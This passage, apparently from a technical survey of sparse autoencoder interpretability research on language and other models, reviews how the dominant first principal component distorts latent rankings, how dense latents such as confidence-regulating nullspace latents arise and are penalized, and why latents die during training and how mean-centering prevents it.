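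The other remedy is to keep the existing dictionary but exclude latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the importance ranking. This removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the active latents from the ranking.

| Model | Top 50 that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, aligned latents excluded | Top 50 that recur, bypass | Error outside PC1, bypass | Reduction in damage to the model, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
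| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 21.8% | 44% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 13.7% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 24.3% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 22.3% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 20.6% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% | 3% |

The last column refers to the rise in the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

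Excluding the aligned latents gives a reproducible ranking with almost no extra work, but it doesn't change the dictionary's reconstruction. Bypass also improves the reconstruction, though the gain is large only in Qwen. At tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1. Ordinary tokens use only one to three such latents in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but 27 in Qwen, so removing PC1 in Qwen frees much of the dictionary's capacity at every token.

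Part of the improvement comes from the stored PC1 value, which acts as a 65th number per token. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate, it kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models.

Between 44% and 68% of all latents recurred with or without bypass, so bypass does not make dictionaries reproducible in general. PC1 explains the instability at the top of the ranking, but not the wider disagreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found. An analysis that uses bypass also has to track PC1 as a separate term, because the latents no longer represent it.

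The distortion also occurs in vision transformers. In the base-size DINOv2, PC1 held 96% of the variance in the patch vectors, and an SAE with a reported error of 1.3% had an error of 34% outside PC1. In the version with trained registers, PC1 held only 4% of the variance, and the reported error of 43% was close to the 44% error outside PC1. Most of the difference between the two reported errors comes from PC1, but someone comparing them would conclude that registers had made the dictionary much worse. In DINOv2, bypass lowered the error outside PC1 by only one percentage point, and the share of all latents that recurred fell from 29% to 17%.

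### Whether the corrected ranking is more useful

A latent can be reproducible without being informative, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the new top latents were easier to explain. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the average score of the 100 most important latents from 0.55 to 0.73. Scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two other Pythia models.

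The scores fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, the tiles are active almost only at the first token, which probably makes them very easy to describe. If so, the standard dictionary scored well because of latents that reveal little about the text, and the lower score is not a loss. Delisle and Tan did not test this explanation.

The gains also depended on how hard the test was and which model wrote the descriptions. In a harder test, where the inactive examples came from texts that activated a similar latent, the scores for GPT-2 and Qwen no longer improved when the model Mistral wrote the descriptions, but they still rose when a Qwen model did. Classifiers that used 20 latents to detect properties such as a review's sentiment did about equally well with either kind of dictionary.

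The steering test gives clearer evidence. Delisle and Tan tried to make each model switch between "is" and "are" by editing only five latents from the top 50. They copied the latents' values from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. As a control, they copied values from a sentence in which only a different noun had changed, which should not affect the verb. With the standard ranking, the edit never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the PC1-aligned latents, it succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. Doubling the strength of the edit raised these rates to 49%, 73% and 47%, while the rates with the standard ranking stayed at or near zero.

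In Gemma-2-2B, the edit worked in about 65% of cases regardless of the ranking, as expected for a model without the problem. But it never worked in Pythia-160M, even with the corrected ranking. In a related experiment, the models had to complete a sentence with the right name. The corrected rankings helped noticeably only in GPT-2, where success rose from 0.4% to 12%. The corrected ranking therefore removes one obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that the top 50 latents include those a particular task requires.

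The ranking also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing a latent's value with its average gave nearly the same result as zeroing it. So did replacing the value at every token with a random one from other tokens, and only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred under that method. But when Delisle and Tan replaced only non-zero values, using other non-zero values of the same latent, 83% recurred in the standard dictionary and 85% with bypass.

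A likely reason is that tiles in GPT-2 are active mainly at the first token, where their values hardly change between texts. Replacing a value with a random draw from all tokens therefore usually sets it to zero, which breaks the cancellation. Drawing only from the non-zero values gives a number close to the original and preserves the cancellation. This second method did not solve the problem in models whose extreme values also occur at other tokens. It gave 52% in Qwen and 28% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 98% and 96% under bypass. A paper that ranks latents should therefore state the exact replacement rule, because "resample ablation" can refer to either method.

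### Exclusion rules in released dictionaries

Most published dictionaries already filter or rescale the activations in ways that reduce the influence of PC1. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models, omits padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The dictionaries that OpenAI released for GPT-2 keep all tokens but scale every activation to length one. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, removed activations with extremely large norms to stabilize training, but did not state the cutoff. They note that these outliers occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

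For each collection, Delisle and Tan calculated a ratio that measures how much the reported error understates the error outside PC1. A ratio of 1 means the two errors are equal.

| Dictionaries | Treatment of activations | Median ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | No start, end or padding tokens | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Llama Scope | No start, end or padding tokens | 1.02 | 1.06 |
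| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Every vector scaled to length one | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | No start, end or padding tokens | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-Scope, evaluated on all tokens | Extreme norms removed in training only | 99 | 220 |
| Qwen-Scope, early and middle layers, evaluated without extreme norms | Extreme norms removed throughout | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The same rule worked well for Llama Scope but poorly for Gemma Scope 2, where the typical ratio of 2.1 implies that PC1 still held about half of the variance after the special tokens were removed. The choice of scale also matters. For the same OpenAI GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled vectors and 10.9 in the original activation space.

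*Qwen-Scope* doesn't state its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In the early and middle layers, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of activations. That is about one token per 128-token text, which fits the observation that most outliers occur at the first token. But in a late layer, the two lower cutoffs reduced the ratio from 4.0 to 1.1, while the highest removed nothing. A reader who doesn't know the cutoff can therefore reproduce the filter in some layers but not in others.

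A simpler rule is to drop the first position of every text. This nearly eliminates PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also works in GPT-2, where PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4%, but not in Pythia-1.4B, where the share fell only from 96% to 92%. Even in Llama, the rule works only if the text starts with the special beginning-of-sequence token. Without that token, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first position.

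Long texts can contain further extreme vectors far from the start. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports tokens in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek and Qwen models, including one at position 2,768, with norms at least ten times the average. Their vectors point in nearly the same direction as the first token's, and in DeepSeek-14B they emerge only around layer 22. A rule based on norms would catch these vectors, unlike one based on position.

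Filtering makes reconstructions worse when researchers later apply the dictionary to the tokens excluded from its training. On all tokens, one early-layer Qwen-Scope dictionary had an error of 102%, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs without extreme activations. When they replaced GPT-2's activations with the filtered SAE's reconstructions at every token, the loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. On ordinary tokens, the filtered GPT-2 dictionary was about as accurate as one trained with bypass. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the filtered dictionary was worse even on ordinary tokens, with an error outside PC1 of 34%, compared with 28% for the standard SAE and 24% for bypass.

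### Whitening as an alternative

Whitening reduces the influence of PC1 without removing it. It rotates the activations so that each coordinate is one principal component, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

y_i = e_i · (x − x̄) / √(λ_i + ε)

Here e_i is the direction of component i, λ_i is its variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. Standardizing the raw coordinates, as in the work on cosine similarity, equalizes their variances, while whitening also removes the correlations between them.

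Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy of single-latent classifiers rose from about 75% to 81% for both L1-trained and TopK SAEs. Two measures of how cleanly latents separate different concepts improved substantially for the L1-trained SAEs but not significantly for TopK. The share of variance explained fell by about four percentage points in both.

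Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may waste capacity because it gives directions that contain only noise the same weight as all others. Their method leaves PC1 some of its influence because it undoes the whitening before computing the reconstruction error in training, so a mistake along PC1 counts as much as it would without whitening. Only the encoder's input and the sparsity penalty use the whitened data.

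Delisle and Tan compared whitening with bypass in Qwen-2.5-7B, using the same number of coefficients. Whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39%, bypass lowered it by 38%, and both produced about the same loss in the language model. Whitening raised the total error from 0.04% to 0.10%, so the whitened dictionary, though better, would have ranked below the standard one on the usual score.

Whitening and bypass gave similar results in Qwen because of the size of ε, which Delisle and Tan set to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. The average remaining direction in Qwen has only about three ten-millionths of PC1's variance, so ε determines how much most of these directions are rescaled, and they all change by nearly the same factor. Whitening therefore mainly shrinks PC1 relative to the rest, much as bypass does. In GPT-2, where PC1 is less extreme, the two methods again gave nearly the same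 error outside PC1, but the language model's loss was higher with whitening (4.14) than with bypass (4.12) or the standard SAE (4.11).

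## Latents that fire on many tokens

Researchers have also distrusted dense latents, those active on more than about 10% of tokens, because a sparse dictionary is supposed to describe each token with a few specific latents. Most dense latents do not reconstruct the first principal component (PC1); in Gemma 2 2B, only one pair lies mainly along it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind published a way to train dictionaries with almost no dense latents. Other work from that year found that some dense latents carry signals the model uses.

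### Why dense latents looked like a defect

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs and compared them with TopK and Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE computes separately which latents are active and how strongly, and uses an L1 penalty. The team trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and counted how often each latent was active in 10,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. The JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had a larger number of dense latents, meaning ones that fire on many tokens, than the Gated dictionaries. Dense JumpReLU latents also tended to be harder to interpret than other latents, though less so in sparser dictionaries.

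Fewer than 0.06% of the latents were dense, which is at most 79 in a dictionary of this size, but they make up a much larger share of the latents active on each token. If 79 latents are each active on 20% of tokens, about 16 of them are active on an average token. In a dictionary that uses 100 latents per token, that is 16% of the active latents.

Human raters found 405 randomly chosen latents similarly interpretable across the three SAE types. Only 0.06% of latents are dense, so a sample of that size would most likely contain none, and the result is not evidence about whether dense latents are interpretable.

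### A penalty on frequency

Averaged over many tokens, the L0 penalty equals Σ_i p_i, where p_i is the share of tokens on which latent i is active (its activation density). One latent active on 40% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 40 latents active on 1% each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this as the reason dense latents remain after training. Nothing in the loss discourages a dense latent that helps the reconstruction. They note that a similar argument applies to TopK SAEs.

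Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the density:

S = Σ_i (p_i + p_i²/p₀)

Here p₀ is a frequency the researchers choose. The squared term adds little to the penalty on latents with densities far below p₀, but it makes up most of the penalty on latents far above it. With p₀ = 0.1, the latent active on 40% of tokens has a penalty of 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0, while the 40 rarer ones have a combined penalty of only 0.44. The team kept the linear term because a purely squared penalty is too weak on rare latents and produces a dictionary that lacks very rare latents as well as very common ones.

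They trained dictionaries with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and barely changed the distribution of the other latents' densities. With the same number of active latents, these dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than a standard JumpReLU SAE but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* had suggested that JumpReLU might lose its advantage over Gated SAEs without dense latents, but in this model it kept at least part of that advantage.

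The team scored interpretability by how well a language model's description of a latent predicted the latent's activations, but an average over all latents can be misleading. A dictionary would have an excellent average score if nearly every latent responded to one specific pair of words, even if a few thousand meaningless dense latents did all the reconstruction. The team therefore also weighted each latent's score by its density.

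The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. On the weighted score, dictionaries with the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU ones, although Gated SAEs scored best when few latents were active per token. In nearly all dictionaries, the weighted score fell as more latents became active per token. In those with the penalty, it rose again beyond a certain number of active latents, and the team had no good explanation for this.

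### Whether the penalty removes noise or splits signals

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents is a good idea. Some might represent meaningful directions that researchers have not yet interpreted. The penalty might also just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. With p₀ = 0.1, for example, replacing a latent active on 40% of tokens with four that fire on different tokens, each active on 10%, lowers the penalty from 2.0 to 0.8, even if the reconstruction and the average number of active latents stay the same.

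One reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the penalty, objected in the comments that the method was ad hoc. The reader argued that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses all the time, in which case splitting them would make the dictionary describe the model less well, even if its interpretability scores improved. The reader also saw no reason to penalize the spread of the densities rather than only their average. The standard sparsity loss at least has a mathematical rationale, since it relates to finding the shortest description of the activations.

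The authors agreed that the penalty might well be splitting real signals. They said they would probably have checked this further if they had kept working on SAEs, but the same post announced that they were making SAEs a lower priority. They rejected the general complaint about ad hoc training methods, however. They argued that such methods have a long history of working surprisingly well in machine learning, and that what matters is whether the evaluation metrics measure what researchers care about. The reader accepted this principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet it.

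The reader's doubt seems justified. Suppose a model has one direction that is active in all texts, and the penalized dictionary splits it into one latent for legal documents, another for code, and so on. Each latent is easy to describe, so the weighted score rises, and the reconstruction hardly changes. Neither metric shows that these latents represent a single signal in the model.

Smith and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may also split dense latents. The densities in *Jumping Ahead* fit this suggestion. Gated SAEs had few latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, but they had a group that fired on 1% to 10%, where one would expect to find the pieces of a split latent. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs of similar sparsity lacked this group. In a comment on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a member of the JumpReLU team guessed that an L1 penalty would remove dense latents from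 JumpReLU SAEs as well, but the team had not checked.

### Removing the dense directions and retraining

When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the dense directions from the activations and retrained the SAE, few dense latents formed. Removing any group of directions might have had the same effect, so they ran a control with TopK SAEs on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25), removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents instead.

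In dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, far more dense latents formed in the control than after the removal of the dense subspace. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents. Their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The control matches the number of latents but not necessarily the variance they account for. SAEs might form dense latents wherever a few directions have large variance, whatever those directions represent. The paper also found that, apart from the pair along PC1, dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five principal components, which makes this possibility less likely.

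The experiment is therefore good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the corresponding directions. Testing that requires changing them while the model runs.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score:

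s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

Here e_i and d_i are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i. If another latent's encoder and decoder directions both point the opposite way, each cosine is close to −1 and the product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the team checked that scores this high came only from opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, and in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

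A likely reason is that a latent's value can't be negative. Suppose the model stores a signal along direction d, with a value of +3 at one token and −2 at another. A latent along d can represent the +3 but not the −2, so the dictionary needs a second latent along −d with a value of 2. If the signal is rarely zero and is positive about half the time, each latent is active on about half the tokens.

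An analyst who looks at only one of the two latents sees half the signal, which may contribute to the low interpretability scores. Subtracting one latent's value from the other's recovers the original signed number.

### Six types of dense latent

Sun and colleagues next studied the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 latents each, for all layers of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six types and defined an automatic test for each type.

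| Type | What it appears to track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current subject, which differs between texts | More than 75% of the changes under steering go in the expected direction |
| Nullspace | For some, how confident the prediction is | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output scores least |
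| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | These word classes predict its activity with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
| PC1 | The first principal component | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 |

It makes sense for position signals to be dense, because a model must always track how far it is into a sentence to predict when a period is likely. The test measured distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text. Line breaks are only a rough sign of a new paragraph, but the paragraph latents did not respond to those the team had inserted merely for formatting.

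The alphabet latents show how arbitrary the 10% cutoff can be. In the final layer, 114 latents passed the test, but only 21 were dense. One latent for the letter R was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most started with R. A narrower latent for tokens starting with "br" was active on only 0.6%. A frequency penalty would therefore discourage the broad latents in this family but not the narrow ones.

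The cutoff also affects the counts in the first five layers, where the number of latents that fire on just over 10% of tokens jumps from layer to layer. Most of these latents are meaningful-word latents. Sun and colleagues attribute the jumps to variability in SAE training, because the jumps don't appear at cutoffs of 20% or 30%.

The interpretation of the context-binding latents is more speculative. These latents, mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long passages, and their apparent subject changes from text to text. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

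To test the effect of such pairs, the team had the model continue a text while they added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the example passages for one latent or the other. In the best cases, about four-fifths of the changes in judgment went in the expected direction. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

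Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like slots that hold whatever the text is currently about. They acknowledge that the latents could instead represent a general property that is hard to describe. For example, a direction that separated the main event from the background in any text could produce the same results.

### Latents that regulate confidence

The nullspace latents are the clearest case of dense latents that look like noise but affect the output. Cancedda's work on attention sinks showed that some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the scores the unembedding matrix gives to tokens. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the least effect and measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lay in them. In the final layer, the share was above 20% for only 0.4% of latents. Three-quarters of those latents were dense, and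 these made up 40% of all dense latents in the dictionary.

The usual ways of interpreting a latent fail for nullspace latents. The texts that activate them show no obvious pattern, and the tokens they promote are typically ones the model rarely saw in training.

A direction that has no direct effect on the scores can still change how confident the model is, because the model normalizes its final vector h before computing them. Let c be the part of h that affects the scores and n the part in the nullspace. With the learned normalization weights folded into the unembedding matrix W_U, the scores are

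W_U · RMSNorm(c + n) ≈ √d · W_U c / ‖c + n‖

Increasing n lengthens the vector and shrinks all scores by the same factor. The ranking of the candidate tokens stays the same, but their probabilities become more equal.

For example, suppose c has length 3, n has length 4, and the two are perpendicular, so their sum has length 5. If the scores of two candidate tokens differ by 1.2, the softmax gives them probabilities of 77% and 23%. Removing n reduces the length to 3 and increases the difference to 1.2 × 5/3 = 2.0, which changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%.

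Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

In the example, removing n lowers the entropy from 0.54 to 0.37. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) had already linked the nullspace to entropy regulation through normalization.

To test whether dense latents take part in this mechanism, Sun and colleagues removed the information along a latent's direction by replacing the activation's value there with a constant taken from the SAE's decoder bias. They did this for the latents most closely aligned with the nullspace and for 50 random latents, then measured how the entropy of the predictions changed.

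Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, and latent 14325 had the largest. The combined activation of this latent and its opposite, latent 13748, correlated strongly with the model's entropy. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy.

The team then repeated the ablation with the normalization factor frozen at its original value, which in the formula means removing n but still dividing by ‖c + n‖. If the latents act only through normalization, the entropy should hardly change. The effect shrank substantially, so the model appears to regulate its confidence along this direction largely through normalization. This is stronger evidence than a correlation or an ordinary ablation, because it tests how the direction works as well as whether it matters.

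An analysis that drops these latents could still explain why the model ranks one token above another, but it would not fully explain the model's confidence.

Some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these might track the attention sink instead. No attention head remains after the final layer to use such a signal, so it would be a leftover there.

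### What remains unexplained

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Even that count may be too high, because the nullspace test shows only a latent's direction and not what the latent does. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features rather than single dense signals, but they can't yet tell the two apart. Their classification covers only one model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity for each layer.

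Dense latents may also span the right subspace without aligning with the model's individual signals. Suppose the model has two signals, a and b, both active at nearly every token. A dictionary can represent them with latents along a and b, or along a + b and a − b. Both options need about the same number of active latents, so the sparsity penalty does little to favor a and b.

An earlier workshop version of the paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, supports this explanation. The dense subspace was consistent across SAEs trained from different seeds, but the individual dense latents were not. Delisle and Tan found similar instability among the latents that reconstruct PC1, though not in the Gemma models. Studying the whole subspace is therefore safer than studying any single dense latent.

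Keeping dense latents in an analysis also carries a risk, because their automatic labels can mislead. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, observed unusual activation behaviour in dictionaries for Llama 3.1 and asked whether automatic labels could hide it. Dense latents seem especially prone to this problem, because a label may fit the texts that activate a latent most strongly but describe poorly the many other tokens on which it is active.

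### Dense units in a transcoder

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest units in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units and found plausible interpretations for six. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP blocks' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing activations. Many of the densest units responded to simple properties of language, such as content words, commas, line breaks or places where a sentence could end.

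Chen and Batson had expected such a large dictionary to break dense units into narrower ones. Because these units persisted, they suspect that all ten have an interpretable role. The note's results are preliminary and its interpretations are best guesses, so this is weaker evidence than the entropy experiment.

The dense transcoder units did not form pairs that point in opposite directions. The two units closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it could, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The units for content words, line breaks and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another.

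This doesn't contradict the results for SAEs. An SAE needs two opposite latents to represent a signal that can be positive or negative, but a transcoder unit represents a step in a computation, and the response to a positive signal doesn't have to be the opposite of the response to a negative one. Whether opposite pairs appear therefore seems to depend on what the tool reconstructs, so their absence isn't evidence that a dense unit is noise.

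### The penalty in Gemma Scope 2

Google's newer dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, still discourage dense latents. Senthooran Rajamanoharan is an author of the penalty post, the paper by Sun and colleagues, and *Gemma Scope 2*, so the team knew of the evidence that some dense latents are functional. McDougall and colleagues changed the method slightly. Their main sparsity penalty pulls the number of active latents towards a target L*:

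λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of latents active at a token. A secondary penalty applies specifically to high-density latents. The paper also reports that, in the dictionaries for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, latents with higher densities score slightly lower on automated interpretability.

The main text doesn't compare dictionaries trained with and without the secondary penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty degrades them, if at all. The earlier DeepMind experiment found a slight loss of reconstruction quality, but this is only a partial guide because that test used a different model and a different form of the penalty. Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of how much information about the model's confidence a dictionary loses. A more direct test would replace the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and compare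 the entropy of the predictions.

If Gemma 3 has a direction like that of latent 14325, these dictionaries may spread it over several rarer latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. Some of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders add a term W_skip x to the prediction, where x is the MLP block's input and W_skip is a learned matrix. This term acts on every token and lets the transcoder model the linear part of the block's computation without using any latents. It improved the reconstruction, and it could in principle carry dense signals that the block passes on linearly.

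Sun and colleagues suggest designing SAEs that reserve capacity for dense subspaces. Delisle and Tan's bypass method already does something similar for one direction, PC1. Extending it to all dense latents would add more to the description of every token. The final-layer dictionary had about 105 dense latents, since the 21 dense alphabet latents were a fifth of the total. If most of these form opposite pairs, they span roughly 50 directions, and storing them separately would add about 50 numbers per token.

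## Latents and neurons that never fire

Papers call a unit "dead" if it never fires on any text that researchers try. They report how many dead units there are and leave them out of the analysis. The word covers three situations. Training may have left a latent in a state that no realistic input can activate. A latent may work properly but respond to something so rare that the sample doesn't contain it. Or the unit may be a neuron of the language model itself. Leaving out a latent that responds to rare inputs loses something the model computes, which isn't the case for a latent that no realistic input can activate.

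### Latents that are dead before training starts

A dead latent, one that never fires, wastes a place in the dictionary. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the same settings on different models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They traced most of the difference to the average of the activations.

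A latent fires only if its pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before applying ReLU or TopK, is high enough. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation is the dot product of the latent's encoder direction w_i and the activation x. With μ as the average activation, it splits into two parts:

z_i = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first part is a shift that is the same for every input, and the second is a signal that depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 at every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's signal also has a standard deviation of about 1, a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate shifts the latent by +10, so it fires on every input. A weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10, so it never fires.

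Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The ratio is high when some outlier dimensions are large and nearly constant across all tokens.

The death rate follows from γ because the encoder directions start out as random vectors of length one. In a space with d coordinates, the shifts of different latents then follow roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. A typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. Over N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A latent whose shift lies further below zero than that never gets a positive pre-activation. The share of such latents is

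P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of coordinates cancels out, so the formula applies to models of any width.

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to be among the k highest of all n latents on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts almost entirely determine the ranking, and the bar is about t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations of the shifts above zero. The share that never clears it is

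P(dead by TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15. With 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26 and C/γ is 0.284, so the predicted share of latents whose pre-activations are never positive is Φ(−0.284), or 39%. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, so the predicted share that never fire is Φ(2.42 − 0.284), or 98%, including the 39%. Simon and colleagues measured the same 98% in the untrained AlphaFold3 dictionary.

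They tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, without any fitted parameters. They had first normalized each token's vector, because differences in vector length between tokens inflate σ. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B reversed to −0.61.

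A high rank correlation shows that the formulas put the layers in roughly the right order, but the predicted rates of dead latents can still be wrong. For the middle layer of ESM3, a protein language model, γ is about 8 and the TopK formula predicts a rate of 97%, but the measured rate was 83%. A likely reason is that signals in ESM3's middle layers are more extreme than a normal distribution predicts. In one layer, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some latents predicted to be dead.

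### Why auxiliary losses help only sometimes

A dead latent receives no gradient, so it can revive only if other parts of the SAE change. Simon and colleagues studied this process on artificial data. Latents that were dead only because TopK selected others revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the selected latents' activations shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations revived as the bias that the SAE subtracts from every input approached μ, which removed their shifts. These latents stayed dead when the team froze the bias.

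When γ was 5 or less, the bias moved about 99% of the way to μ within 200,000 steps. When γ was 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead. The bias moves slowly partly because the live latents learn to reconstruct the average first, which leaves little error to move it.

The usual remedy, an auxiliary loss called AuxK, trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. But it applies ReLU first, so a latent with only negative pre-activations gets no gradient from it either. AuxK mainly helps latents whose pre-activations are near zero. When the winning latents' activations shrink, some live latents fall below zero and die, and AuxK prevents much of this. At a γ of 10 to 20, latents that die this way make up a large share of those that stay dead. At 30 or more, most of the dead latents were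 dead from the beginning, and AuxK helps little.

The benefit therefore varies between models. In ESM3's middle layer, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to 25%. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that a similar loss nearly eliminated dead latents in SAEs for medical text search. In a dictionary of 9,216 latents for Gemini embeddings, the loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with 64 active latents per text, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128. If the same mechanism is at work, those embeddings should have a low or moderate γ.

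Earlier revival methods also treated dead latents as a training problem. Bricken and colleagues paused training at four points to find latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They set each one's direction to match an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, and gave it small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that "ghost grads", which give dead latents a gradient, were a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

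### Subtracting the mean

If the shift causes latents to die, removing it should keep them alive. Simon and colleagues removed it by mean-centering, which starts the bias at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. Without an auxiliary loss, the share of dead latents at the start of training fell from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the correlations, because the intervention changes only the suspected cause.

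The latents that mean-centering saved were also useful. In ESM3, a mean-centered dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while a standard dictionary four times as large captured 73.

Bricken and colleagues had already initialised their bias at the centre of the data in 2023, but Simon and colleagues note that later Anthropic releases omitted this step. A commenter on the forum post *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* describes a related remedy, a small penalty on differences between the latents' average pre-activations. A latent's average pre-activation is its shift plus its bias, so the penalty acts on the quantity that, according to the theory, causes dead latents. The commenter reported that the penalty almost eliminated dead latents, but this is an anecdote, not a controlled test.

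Mean-centering failed in one model, the genomic Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start. Four of its 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so TopK can select only latents aligned with those four. After whitening, no latents were dead.

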